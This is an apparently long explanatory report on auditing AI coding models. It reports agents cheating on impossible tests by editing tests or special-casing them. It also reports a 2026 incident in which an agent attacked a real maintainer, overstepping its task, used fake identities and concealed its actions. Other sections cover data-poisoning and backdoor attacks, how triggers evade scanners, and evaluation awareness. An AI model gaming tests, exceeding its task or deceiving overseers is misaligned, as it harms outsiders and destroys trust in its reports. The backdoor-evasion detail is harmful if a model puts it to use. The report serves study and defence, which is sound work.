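Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models hard to poison because 0.1% of their data is an enormous amount of text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model's data included 100, 250 or 500 documents planted to create a harmless backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after a trigger.

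The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, with no visible effect on the attack. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter enough of Wikipedia to make up about 0.27% of a commonly used training dataset, which is more than a thousand times the share used in the attack.

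The number of planted examples also mattered more than their percentage when the team fine-tuned finished models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this held even when the number of clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

The study shows that a model's size doesn't protect it, but 250 files on GitHub might not be enough to make a commercial agent write unsafe queries. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour to teach, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complex one would need more examples. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that made a model switch languages.

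*Poison with Style*, presented at ICML in 2026, tests a more harmful fault but assumes the attacker has much more control. The attacker fine-tunes an open coding model and publishes it for others to download. A particular style of code formatting triggers the fault. Many projects format their code automatically, so developers can set off the fault without anyone tampering with their requests. Tran and colleagues found that 68% of the popular Python projects they examined required contributors to follow a formatting style.

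The table gives results for a poisoned version of Qwen2.5-Coder with 32 billion parameters. Each cell shows the percentage of answers that contained the planted flaw, first with the trigger and then without it.

| Planted flaw | Programs like the attacker's training data | Real programs that do related work | Real programs chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing checks on input | 94.9 / 3.2 | 90.9 / 5.8 | 46.8 / 1.4 |
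| Access to files outside the intended folder | 87.6 / 12.8 | 64.8 / 5.4 | 29.8 / 0.0 |
| Running an attacker's system commands | 93.0 / 24.4 | 80.9 / 3.6 | 30.8 / 0.4 |
| Running an attacker's code in a visitor's browser | 94.1 / 17.7 | 95.2 / 9.5 | 83.2 / 0.6 |
| SQL injection | 67.2 / 25.3 | 35.3 / 1.1 | 1.0 / 0.0 |

The 95% rate for missing input checks, highlighted in the paper's abstract, comes from the test most favourable to the attacker. For SQL injection, the flaw in the voucher example, the rate was 35% in real programs that query databases and 1% in randomly chosen ones. The original model produced the flaw in 4% of its answers for the same database programs with the trigger formatting, so the attack made the flaw about eight times as common in those programs.

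Asking for secure code made almost no difference to these rates. In a smaller model, extra training on secure programs lowered them by at most 12 percentage points. But Tran and colleagues counted only flaws that the static analyser CodeQL could find, so a team that ran CodeQL on every patch could catch the same flaws even if it didn't suspect an attack. They report that a different scanner, CodeShield, did not stop the attack.

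### Inspecting the training data

The most direct check is to look for planted examples in the training data, before or after training. DataTrust would do this automatically. The check requires outside-the-box access to the data. Improta measured how well three methods find poisoned examples that have no trigger, using 1,200 Python programs, each paired with a description.

Two of the methods examine how a trained model represents each example internally. Spectral signature analysis looks for examples that stand out along the main directions of variation. Activation clustering sorts the examples into two groups and treats one as suspicious. The third is static analysis, which Improta did with a tool called Semgrep.

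When 60 of the 1,200 examples were poisoned, Semgrep found 35 of them and wrongly flagged 80 clean ones. Spectral signatures did best with a model called CodeT5+, but found only 28% of the poisoned examples, and 86% of the examples they flagged were clean. Clustering was unstable, and one version flagged 61% of the examples in entirely clean data. The two internal methods had worked better in earlier studies with triggers, probably because a trigger gives the poisoned examples something in common.

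Even Semgrep's result would be hard to use on a large collection. Suppose a million files include 250 planted ones. At the same error rates, Semgrep would flag about 146 planted files and 70,000 clean ones, so a reviewer would have to read about 480 flagged files for each planted one. Deleting every flagged file would be quicker, but it would remove 7% of the clean data and leave about 104 planted files. That might stop an attack like the one by Souly and colleagues, which failed with 100 documents, but nobody knows how many planted files it takes to make a model write insecure code.

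Improta's models were small and old, but this doesn't affect Semgrep's figures because Semgrep scans only the data. Its main weakness is that it can miss code written to evade static analysis. It also can't distinguish planted vulnerabilities from accidental ones, although a developer who wants a safer model has good reason to remove both.

Auditors often have no training data to inspect. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *ToxScreen* that an attacker may have deleted the poisoned examples, and that developers of open models often publish the weights without the data.

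### Comparing behaviour across inputs

An auditor with only black-box access can change a detail that shouldn't affect security and see whether the code becomes less secure. For the voucher bug, the auditor could format the shop's repository in several styles, run the agent many times on each version and compare the share of patches with a flaw. This would work quickly against the attack by Tran and colleagues, because at a flaw rate of 35%, ten database programs in the trigger style would contain at least one flaw about 99% of the time.

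It is hard to know what to change in the input, because the signal that triggers the backdoor could be a date, a company's name, the language of the comments or a combination of these. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) describes an earlier attack in which several signals had to appear together. With 20 yes-or-no features, there are more than a million combinations to test.

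Hasan and Hossain try to avoid guessing the trigger. They give a model an ordinary opening, such as a request for a joke, and feed each answer back as the next input for up to ten steps. The text gradually drifts towards the material the model was last trained on, which may include the trigger. They tested six open models with 3 to 15 billion parameters, which they had backdoored themselves, using 20 openings for each.

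The method exposed five of the six models, while repeating the same opening succeeded for only one of the 120 pairs of model and opening. But an individual loop usually failed, with a detection rate of 19.2% per opening. If every opening had the same independent chance of success, 20 of them would expose a model 98.6% of the time. The rate clearly differs between models, though, because one was never exposed, and using more openings may not help with resistant models.

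The method also depends on recognising the bad output. The planted answers were explicit malicious strings that a keyword search could find, yet there were still two false alarms. Shortening the loops to four steps removed them and kept all five detections. An unsafe query in an otherwise normal program would be much harder to notice, so these results provide little evidence about whether the method can detect backdoors that produce insecure code.

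Poisoning can also change ordinary benchmark scores. Tran and colleagues put the loss below 5% in their abstract, but their detailed results show that the poisoned models scored 2.5 to 11.6 percentage points lower than the original on HumanEval problems. Hughes and colleagues found shifts of up to 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, while scores on three other benchmarks barely changed. An auditor can detect such changes only by comparing the model with a clean version. Many harmless kinds of further training also change scores, so a drop is at most a reason to look more closely.

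### Searching the weights for a trigger

With white-box access, an auditor can search for the trigger itself. Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues published in February 2026, needs the model's files but no training data or clean copy for comparison. It works in four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and collects 510 outputs at different settings. Backdoored models often repeat the planted examples this way, including the trigger.
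2. It looks for fragments of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It puts each fragment x in front of ordinary requests and calculates a score.
4. It takes the ten fragments with the lowest scores and compares the model's answers with and without each one.

The score in step 3 combines three effects that a trigger tends to have:

L(x) = average over requests r of [γ·A(x, r) + δ·H(x, r) + ζ·D(x, r)]

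A measures how much attention the model gives the fragment while it processes the rest of the request. A is low for a trigger because the model handles the trigger almost separately. H is mainly the entropy of the answer, which is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to one token at each step. D measures how probable the model's usual answer remains, and it falls when the fragment changes the model's behaviour. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each part.

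The scanner detected 36 of 41 models trained to give a fixed reply. It also detected five of six models trained to write insecure code, the most relevant published result for coding models. These models counted as detected if one of the ten fragments at least doubled the share of their programs that CodeQL flagged as vulnerable. In one of the five, the fragment looked nothing like the real trigger but still made the model write insecure code.

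Six models are too few to estimate the detection rate reliably. If the scanner's true detection rate were only 42%, it would still catch at least five of six about one time in twenty. The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models in the fixed-reply test, but by the calculation used earlier for injection attacks, this is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 21%. Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the scanner needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour. This is true of the first three steps, but in the fourth an auditor has to decide what kind of change to measure. For insecure code, the researchers used a security scan.

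Detection rates from one set of backdoored models may not hold for another. Hasan and Hossain report that an earlier detector, BAIT, reached an average AUC of 0.98 in its developers' own tests, and that another, ICLScan, was nearly perfect. On Microsoft's models, BAIT's detection rate ranged from 43% to 92%, depending on the model family, and ICLScan's from 0% to 67%. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran these comparisons themselves and may have tuned their own scanner better than its rivals. But the detection rates of Microsoft's scanner could fall too when somebody else chooses the backdoors.

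*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind the scanner's first step on a backdoor triggered by a topic and manner of writing instead of a fixed phrase. Only one of 512 unprompted outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have activated it. The test used simple sampling at one setting, so it didn't evaluate the full scanner. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that triggers that vary or depend on context are a gap in their scanner. The formatting style in *Poison with Style* is such a trigger, because it has no recurring phrase for the scanner to find.

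The scanner also works better when part of a trigger is enough to activate the backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of the trigger was often enough, and in some models a single token worked. Souly and colleagues found that their backdoors mostly stayed inactive when they used a similar but different trigger. An attacker who expects a scan could try to build a backdoor that responds only to the exact trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes the scanner as one part of a broader defence and says the scanner works best on backdoors with a fixed reply.

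*ToxScreen* tests a simpler search on about 800 backdoored models, none of them built for code. The auditor has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering harmful requests. The search inserts each of about 24,000 candidate tokens into a set of requests and ranks the tokens by how often the behaviour appears. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 model-attack combinations. However, Hughes and colleagues had included it among the candidates, and a real auditor couldn't be sure of doing so. If the trigger were a pair of tokens, there would be about 576 million ordered pairs to try.

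The search can also find strings that nobody planted. Many language models stop following their safety rules when they receive certain odd strings, known as jailbreaks. In one Llama model, a typical candidate unrelated to the backdoor got the model to answer harmful requests 53% of the time. Three more sophisticated search methods, which use the weights to construct a string step by step, found jailbreaks but never the trigger. Hughes and colleagues conclude that a high-scoring string shows that the behaviour can occur, but doesn't prove that somebody planted it. They could separate most triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how each string changed the model's internal sensitivity, but they developed this test on models whose triggers they knew.

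Once the trigger is known, white-box methods work much better. *LLM Forensics*, a 2026 study from Inria in Paris, used a model's internal features to separate requests with a trigger from those without one almost perfectly. Its backdoors were harmless and only switched the language of the answer. Finding an unknown trigger is harder, even if the auditor knows the bad behaviour. In a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from the behaviour to triggers based on meaning. They succeeded with simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

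### Records of origin

A record of origin shows where each training file came from, when the developer collected it and who changed it afterwards. An auditor needs outside-the-box access to read it. If the record includes a digital fingerprint of each file, the auditor can also check whether anyone has altered the files since.

This check compares files with a record and never looks for poison, so it doesn't have a detection rate like the others. It can reveal a file that somebody replaced after collection, but not code that was already harmful when the developer copied it from a real public repository, because the record would be accurate. Souly and colleagues are most concerned about poisoning through public text of this kind.

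Records are probably most useful after another check has found something. If an auditor traces the unsafe query to one contributor's file, the record shows which other files came from that contributor and which models were trained on them. Without the record, the developer might remove one planted file and leave the rest.

A shop that downloads an open model can make a simpler check by comparing the model's fingerprint with the one its original developer publishes. A mismatch means the files are different, though not necessarily harmful. The attacker in *Poison with Style* would avoid this comparison by presenting the model as a new product, so the shop also has to consider who published it and whether they document its training. Microsoft adds that model files can contain ordinary malware that runs when somebody loads them. Conventional malware scanners look for that, but they can't detect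 a backdoor in the weights.

### A pattern without a known cause

An auditor may find that a model writes worse code in certain circumstances and still not know why. In November 2025, the US security company CrowdStrike reported such a pattern in DeepSeek-R1, an open model from a Chinese company, in *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers*. The researchers gave each model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details to its instructions, such as the type and location of the organisation the code was for. They tried 121 wordings and ran every task five times with each, giving 30,250 answers per model.

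Without any added details, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's answers contained vulnerable code. When the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, the figure was 27.2%. This is a rise of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes as an increase of almost 50% because it measures the change relative to the original rate. Most answers were still free of serious flaws. Mentions of Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, were also associated with less secure code.

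The pattern is plausible but not certain. Each wording produced 250 answers, and among 121 wordings a few would differ noticeably from the baseline by chance. CrowdStrike calls several differences statistically significant but doesn't describe the test or say whether it corrected for the number of comparisons. A language model rated the code, and its ratings matched a person's on 91% of 85 sampled answers. Its mistakes would distort the comparison if they were more common for some wordings, for example because a comment in the code mentioned Tibet.

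Even if the pattern is real, it has at least three possible explanations. Somebody could have planted a backdoor. Training the model to follow official Chinese positions could have taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, which then affected its code. Or the model could have picked up the association from public text without anyone intending it. CrowdStrike says it doesn't have the information to determine the cause, but it considers deliberate training to write insecure code unlikely and favours the second explanation.

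CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and it often showed the pattern more strongly than R1 did. This suggests that the tendency can pass from one model to another through ordinary answers, but it doesn't explain how R1 acquired it. To find out, an auditor would need versions of R1 from before and after each stage of training, and ideally the training data. If the pattern first appeared after the political training, that would support CrowdStrike's explanation. If it was already present in the earliest version, the public text would be a more likely source.

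The shop can act without knowing the cause. It can test a model with its own company name, location and type of business in the instructions, and choose a different model if the code gets worse. The cause matters more to an auditor who is about to accuse a developer of sabotage.

### Insecure habits in an assistant's memory

An assistant can acquire a lasting insecure habit even if nobody attacks it or changes its weights. Some assistants save a user's preferences and apply them in later conversations. Suppose a developer at the web shop turns off a security check while looking for a bug and tells the assistant to remember this preference. Weeks later, the assistant may leave out the same check in code for the live shop.

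*Insecure Coding Preferences in Long-Term Memory* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in ChatGPT, Gemini, Qwen and Grok. For each of 100 Python tasks and 94 tasks in four other languages, the researchers saved a preference for an insecure solution. The share of vulnerable programs rose by 2.7 to 50.3 percentage points, depending on the assistant and language. They matched every saved preference to its task, so a single bad preference would do less damage across a developer's ordinary work. The versions of ChatGPT and Gemini they tested dated from mid-2025.

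This is a borderline case of poisoning. As with a backdoor, a stored instruction makes the assistant write insecure code later, and the user may not notice. ChatGPT mentioned the saved preference in only 2.3% of its answers, and Gemini in 10.3%. Security warnings also increased, but by 5.4 to 14 percentage points less than vulnerabilities did. However, Chen and colleagues assume no attacker, and the user could in principle read the saved text, which is impossible with a behavior stored in the weights.

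The habit is also much easier to detect and remove. A filter that checked saved preferences for security risks caught every risky entry in the study, and vulnerability rates returned to their previous level. The filter was tested only on entries the researchers had written, though, and might miss a vaguer preference. Adding security requirements to the request lowered the share of vulnerable programs by 19.7 to 33.6 percentage points, but it also lowered the share of programs that worked correctly by up to 15.9 points. An auditor who tests an assistant from a new account would miss the habit, because that account has no saved preferences. The audit has to include the memories in the accounts that the shop's developers use.

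## Does a coding agent stay within the task it was given?

An agent can misbehave even when nobody has planted an instruction or poisoned its training data. A developer who asks for the voucher repair expects the agent to do that work, use its access only for that purpose, and report truthfully what it did. An agent that rewrites the failing test hasn't done the work. One that deletes a customer table along the way has misused its access, and one that says it ran the tests when it didn't has reported falsely. Unlike ordinary bugs, these failures may occur even when the agent has all the skill it needs to do the task properly.

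### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating by giving agents tests that no honest solution can pass. It uses 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter programming problems. A language model altered the tests in one of two ways. The "one-off" version changes a single test so that it requires a wrong answer, while in the "conflicting" version the tests require two different answers to the same input. For the voucher bug, the request might specify that expired vouchers give no discount while a test requires ten per cent off.

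For the SWE-bench tasks, the researchers confirmed that both the official fix and an empty patch failed the altered tests. The agents could read and edit the tests and had several chances to submit a solution. Their instructions told them to put the request first, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test contradicted the request. Any pass therefore means that the agent broke its instructions:

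cheating rate = impossible tasks passed / impossible tasks attempted

An honest agent scores 0%. An agent that tries to cheat and fails also counts as honest, so agents try to cheat at least as often as the rate shows.

GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench problems. On the conflicting version of SWE-bench, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks, Claude Opus 4.1 on 50% and OpenAI's o3 on 49%. More capable models generally cheated more, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Agents cheated more often on the impossible versions of easy tasks, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the cause.

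Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. GPT-5 and o3 used a wider range of methods, such as writing code that recognised a particular test or that gave a different answer the second time it received the same input. An automatic warning for altered tests would miss code like this, because it leaves the test files unchanged.

Small changes to the set-up could greatly reduce cheating. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench problems, stricter instructions lowered GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%, but o3 still cheated on 33%. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, strict instructions lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%. Giving it an official way to hand the task back to a person lowered the rate to 9%. The same option lowered o3's rate from 49% to 12% but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests almost eliminated cheating, but the agents then solved fewer ordinary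 tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped the agents from editing the tests, but not from cheating in other ways. The web shop could easily make its tests read-only and tell the agent what to do if a task can't be done as written.

These rates don't show how often an agent cheats in ordinary work, where most tests match the request. But milder conflicts between tests and requests are common. OpenAI's review of SWE-bench Verified found many tests that required details the task never mentioned, and such tests also encourage an agent to work backwards from them. Cheating is harder to find in ordinary runs because nobody knows in advance which runs contain it. When Zhong and colleagues asked Claude models to judge runs known to involve cheating, the models caught 86% to 89% of cases on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench.

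The study's models all date from 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The design is still useful for checking a claim that an agent never alters a test just to make it pass. If a new agent passed none of 349 impossible tasks, its true cheating rate on such tasks could still be as high as 0.9%. The auditor should write new contradictions, since a model may have trained on the published ones.

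### An attack during a government test

In July 2026, agents went beyond their task and involved real people. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, was measuring how well several models could break into a simulated network and retrieve protected data. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents had open internet access to download tools, and AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. Both were common practice in such tests. AISI did not instruct the agents to avoid the internet or leave outsiders alone.

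AISI ran the challenge 122 times. In ten runs, agents took 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

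Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%, but the nine runs weren't independent. One agent had left accounts and instructions on GitHub, and later agents found and used them. In some runs, an error in the prompt also led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. As in *ImpossibleBench*, a task that seemed to have no honest solution may have encouraged the agent to break the rules. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Mythos 5 behaved the same way in some runs where the prompt was correct.

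None of the agents tried to break out of the sandbox. Mythos 5 reached GitHub through internet access that AISI had given it, but used that access for something nobody had asked it to do. An auditor could have learned from the agent's permissions that such an attack was possible, but would have needed a record of its actions to know that it had tried one.

In its first response, quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said the incident showed the need for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. The company's own investigation, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, published in October 2026, was more critical of the model and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

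### Did the model think the target was real?

During the attack, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it had made an honest mistake, better information should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this for AISI by replaying the run from just before the agent submitted the malicious code:

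1. They condensed the record of the run into a summary, as a scaffold does in a long session, and replaced misleading words such as "persona".
2. They added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test.
3. They let a model continue from the summary for up to 50 turns. A simulator without internet access produced the results of its tool calls, so the replay could not affect anyone.
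4. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would harm a real person and whether it was within the scope of the test.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so not every run ended with the model sending malicious code. An auditor who had only asked the model whether an attack would be wrong would have falsely concluded that it would stop.

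An explicit ban worked much better than facts that implied one. When the summary also contained a section telling the agent not to attack, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs. The researchers note that such a rule would normally be in the user's or developer's instructions, and that a model might follow it more reliably there than in a summary. The web shop should therefore state what the agent must not touch instead of expecting it to infer this. It should also block the forbidden actions, because a failure rate of 3 in 25 is far too high for an action like deleting the customer database.

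Five other models also attacked frequently in situations where they said an attack would cause harm, and only Claude Opus 5.5 did not. This result depends on the question's wording. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5 gave answers that clearly conflicted with their behaviour.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. In about 90% of its answers, it cited the project's instruction file for AI coding assistants, though many real developers use such files. In 12%, it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulated world. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid reasons, all of which favoured the conclusion that would let the agent carry on. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks, even when that meant reaching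 a false conclusion. They could not confirm this because they had no access to the details of Anthropic's training.

### Other incidents that summer

On 30 July, two days after AISI discovered the attack, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the incidents also happened during evaluations without the usual safeguards against hacking. The testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner's misconfigured system connected it to the internet. Claude therefore had better reason to think its targets were simulated than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test.

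In September, Anthropic assessed these three incidents and a fourth from the same partner's evaluations. It had searched its records for similar cases, using Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, and found none as serious.

OpenAI also reported an incident that summer in which its agents hacked Hugging Face. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discusses the case as part of a wider pattern in the industry. Painter is president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents involving models from Meta and Google, so the problem isn't confined to one developer's training methods.

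These cases show that agents can attack outsiders without anyone telling them to, but not how often this would happen in a company's daily work. In early August, AISI said there was no clear indication of similar activity outside testing. A model in a hacking exercise is also asked to look for a way in, unlike a model asked to repair a voucher.

### How common is the behaviour?

Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises to find out whether the attack was a rare accident. Each run started with a summary of failed attempts, and the instructions named the permitted target. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else.

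| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason when it held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
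| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both had an attack rate of zero, but for different reasons. When Opus 5.5 held back, it mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong or outside its task. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be too difficult, so it might attack if the opportunity were easier. An auditor who reported only the rates would miss this difference. The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the exercise was still going when the model reached the limit on how much text it can process.

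Claude Opus 5 ran the simulations and classified the results, including its own. A model may judge its own behaviour too leniently, but this is unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one between 1% and 60%.

### When a model recognises a test

The Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but their outputs more often mentioned that they might be in a test of their alignment. AISI's summary of the investigation (AISI, 2026) defines alignment as whether a model reliably acts as intended and respects its limits. A model's recognition that it is being tested, called evaluation awareness, makes a good result weaker evidence of alignment because the model may behave well only when it identifies the situation as a test.

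Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests. Let r₁ be its rate of misbehaviour when it recognises a test, and r₀ the rate when it doesn't. The auditor observes

observed rate = a · r₁ + (1 − a) · r₀

but a customer mainly needs to know r₀, because the customer's work isn't a test. If a model recognises 95% of tests and always behaves well in those, an observed rate of 1% means that r₀ is 20%. If recognising a test makes no difference, r₀ is also 1%. The observed rate alone can't distinguish between these cases.

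It is also hard to measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment test in its written reasoning in only 2% of runs, but when the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified such a test 45% of the time. The question may have prompted an idea that played no part during the run. A model may also recognise a test without writing this down, so if an auditor compares runs with and without stated awareness, the second group could still include runs in which the model had noticed.

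A model may also believe that its surroundings are simulated without thinking that anyone is testing its conduct. This can make a result look worse than it should, because an attack on an imaginary person harms nobody. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. Its 32% attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people, although the attacks were still outside its assigned task.

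Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model says it is in a simulation, because models sometimes say this in real use too. They cite an OpenAI report that a model did so in 0.76% of the company's internal traffic. Mythos 5 attacked a real maintainer while describing him as simulated, so an auditor can't dismiss an attack just because the agent said its target was simulated.

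According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree on whether newer Claude models behaved better because of improved training or because they noticed they were being tested. AISI's researchers say only that they can't confidently credit better alignment. Both explanations could be partly true. Tests that a model can't tell apart from ordinary work would help separate them, and AISI is trying to make its simulations more realistic. Until such tests exist, an auditor should publish how often a model says it is being tested alongside how often it misbehaves.

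### Anthropic's argument that the risk is low

A developer has to decide whether to use and sell a model despite such doubts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. It first claims that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harmful things unnoticed, and then addresses three kinds of misalignment separately.

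| Kind of misalignment | Anthropic's claim about the danger | Would safeguards prevent a catastrophe? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, but only in some contexts | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

The last two claims in the argument are that Anthropic has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

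Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely: experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, how it trained the current models, and its tests of their alignment. It judges that two of these reasons, taken alone, make such misalignment only "unlikely", and the other two only "somewhat unlikely".

Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't all fail for the same cause. If two checks each miss a serious problem one time in five, and they fail independently, both miss it 4% of the time. If both fail because the model recognises tests and behaves well in them, the figure could be as high as 20%. Such evaluation awareness could affect at least two of Anthropic's reasons, the experience with earlier models and the alignment tests. Anthropic acknowledges, as a limitation of its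 argument, that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. It also warns that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly with scale.

Even if the argument is right, the web shop can't learn much from it about its own risk. The argument is about catastrophic harm, and losing every customer record to an agent's mistake would be a disaster for the shop but still far below that threshold.

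### What METR accepted and what it did not

METR published an outside review of this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as their best guess, that the risk had been low as of July. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

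The reviewers called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. This doubt is more serious than a disagreement about the size of the risk, because a method that would produce a "low" rating whatever the actual risk provides little evidence. They also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

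Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers say their conclusions didn't change. They couldn't test the models or check the underlying records, so their agreement is an informed judgment of Anthropic's case rather than independent confirmation of it.

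A conclusion that depends on limited capabilities also becomes outdated sooner than one that depends on good alignment. Each more capable model weakens the main reason for METR's agreement, even if it behaves no worse in tests. An auditor of a coding agent would have to reassess after every major release what the new model could do if it ignored its instructions.

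## Who audits coding models, with what access and under what rules?

METR's review of Anthropic's risk report left questions open because METR read documents but couldn't test the models. AISI's study of Mythos 5 also left questions open, because AISI couldn't see how Anthropic had trained the models it tested. An auditor can only judge what the developer agrees to show, and according to Brundage and colleagues, this access usually depends on individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

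Government institutes such as AISI, non-profits such as METR, and companies such as Gray Swan audit coding models. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were still recommending the creation of a scheme to accredit these auditors.

### What each kind of access allows

Casper and colleagues add two intermediate kinds of access to the three already described. With grey-box access, the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probability of each token. With de facto white-box access, the auditor can run any calculation on the weights but can't copy them.

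| Access | What the auditor can do | Example from an audit of the web shop's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send tasks and attacks, and read the answers | Count how many voucher patches are insecure |
| Grey-box | Also use token probabilities or similar information | Test whether the developer trained on the shop's marked code |
| De facto white-box | Also study, attack and retrain the model on the developer's servers | Search the weights for a backdoor trigger |
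| White-box | Also copy the weights | Run the same search on the auditor's own computers |
| Outside-the-box | Read the training data, code, documents and internal test results | Trace an unsafe database query to the file that taught it |

Black-box tests can reveal failures but can't rule them out, because there are far more possible inputs than anyone can try. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. The auditor can also alter the model's internal activity directly, or train it on a few harmful examples to see whether an ability that the developer suppressed comes back.

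Black-box access also hides the separate parts of a system. In Anthropic's September tests, every successful attack on Fable 5.1 by the stronger Shade attacker came through answers that an older model had written. A tester who saw only the answers would have blamed the wrong model. Asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for looking inside. Casper and colleagues point out that language models often explain their decisions in ways that don't match how they made them.

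Outside-the-box access also saves auditors time. Retraining a model properly can require settings that took the developer weeks or months to find, and an auditor with the developer's code doesn't have to find them again. Internal test results show where the developer has already looked, so the auditor can look elsewhere.

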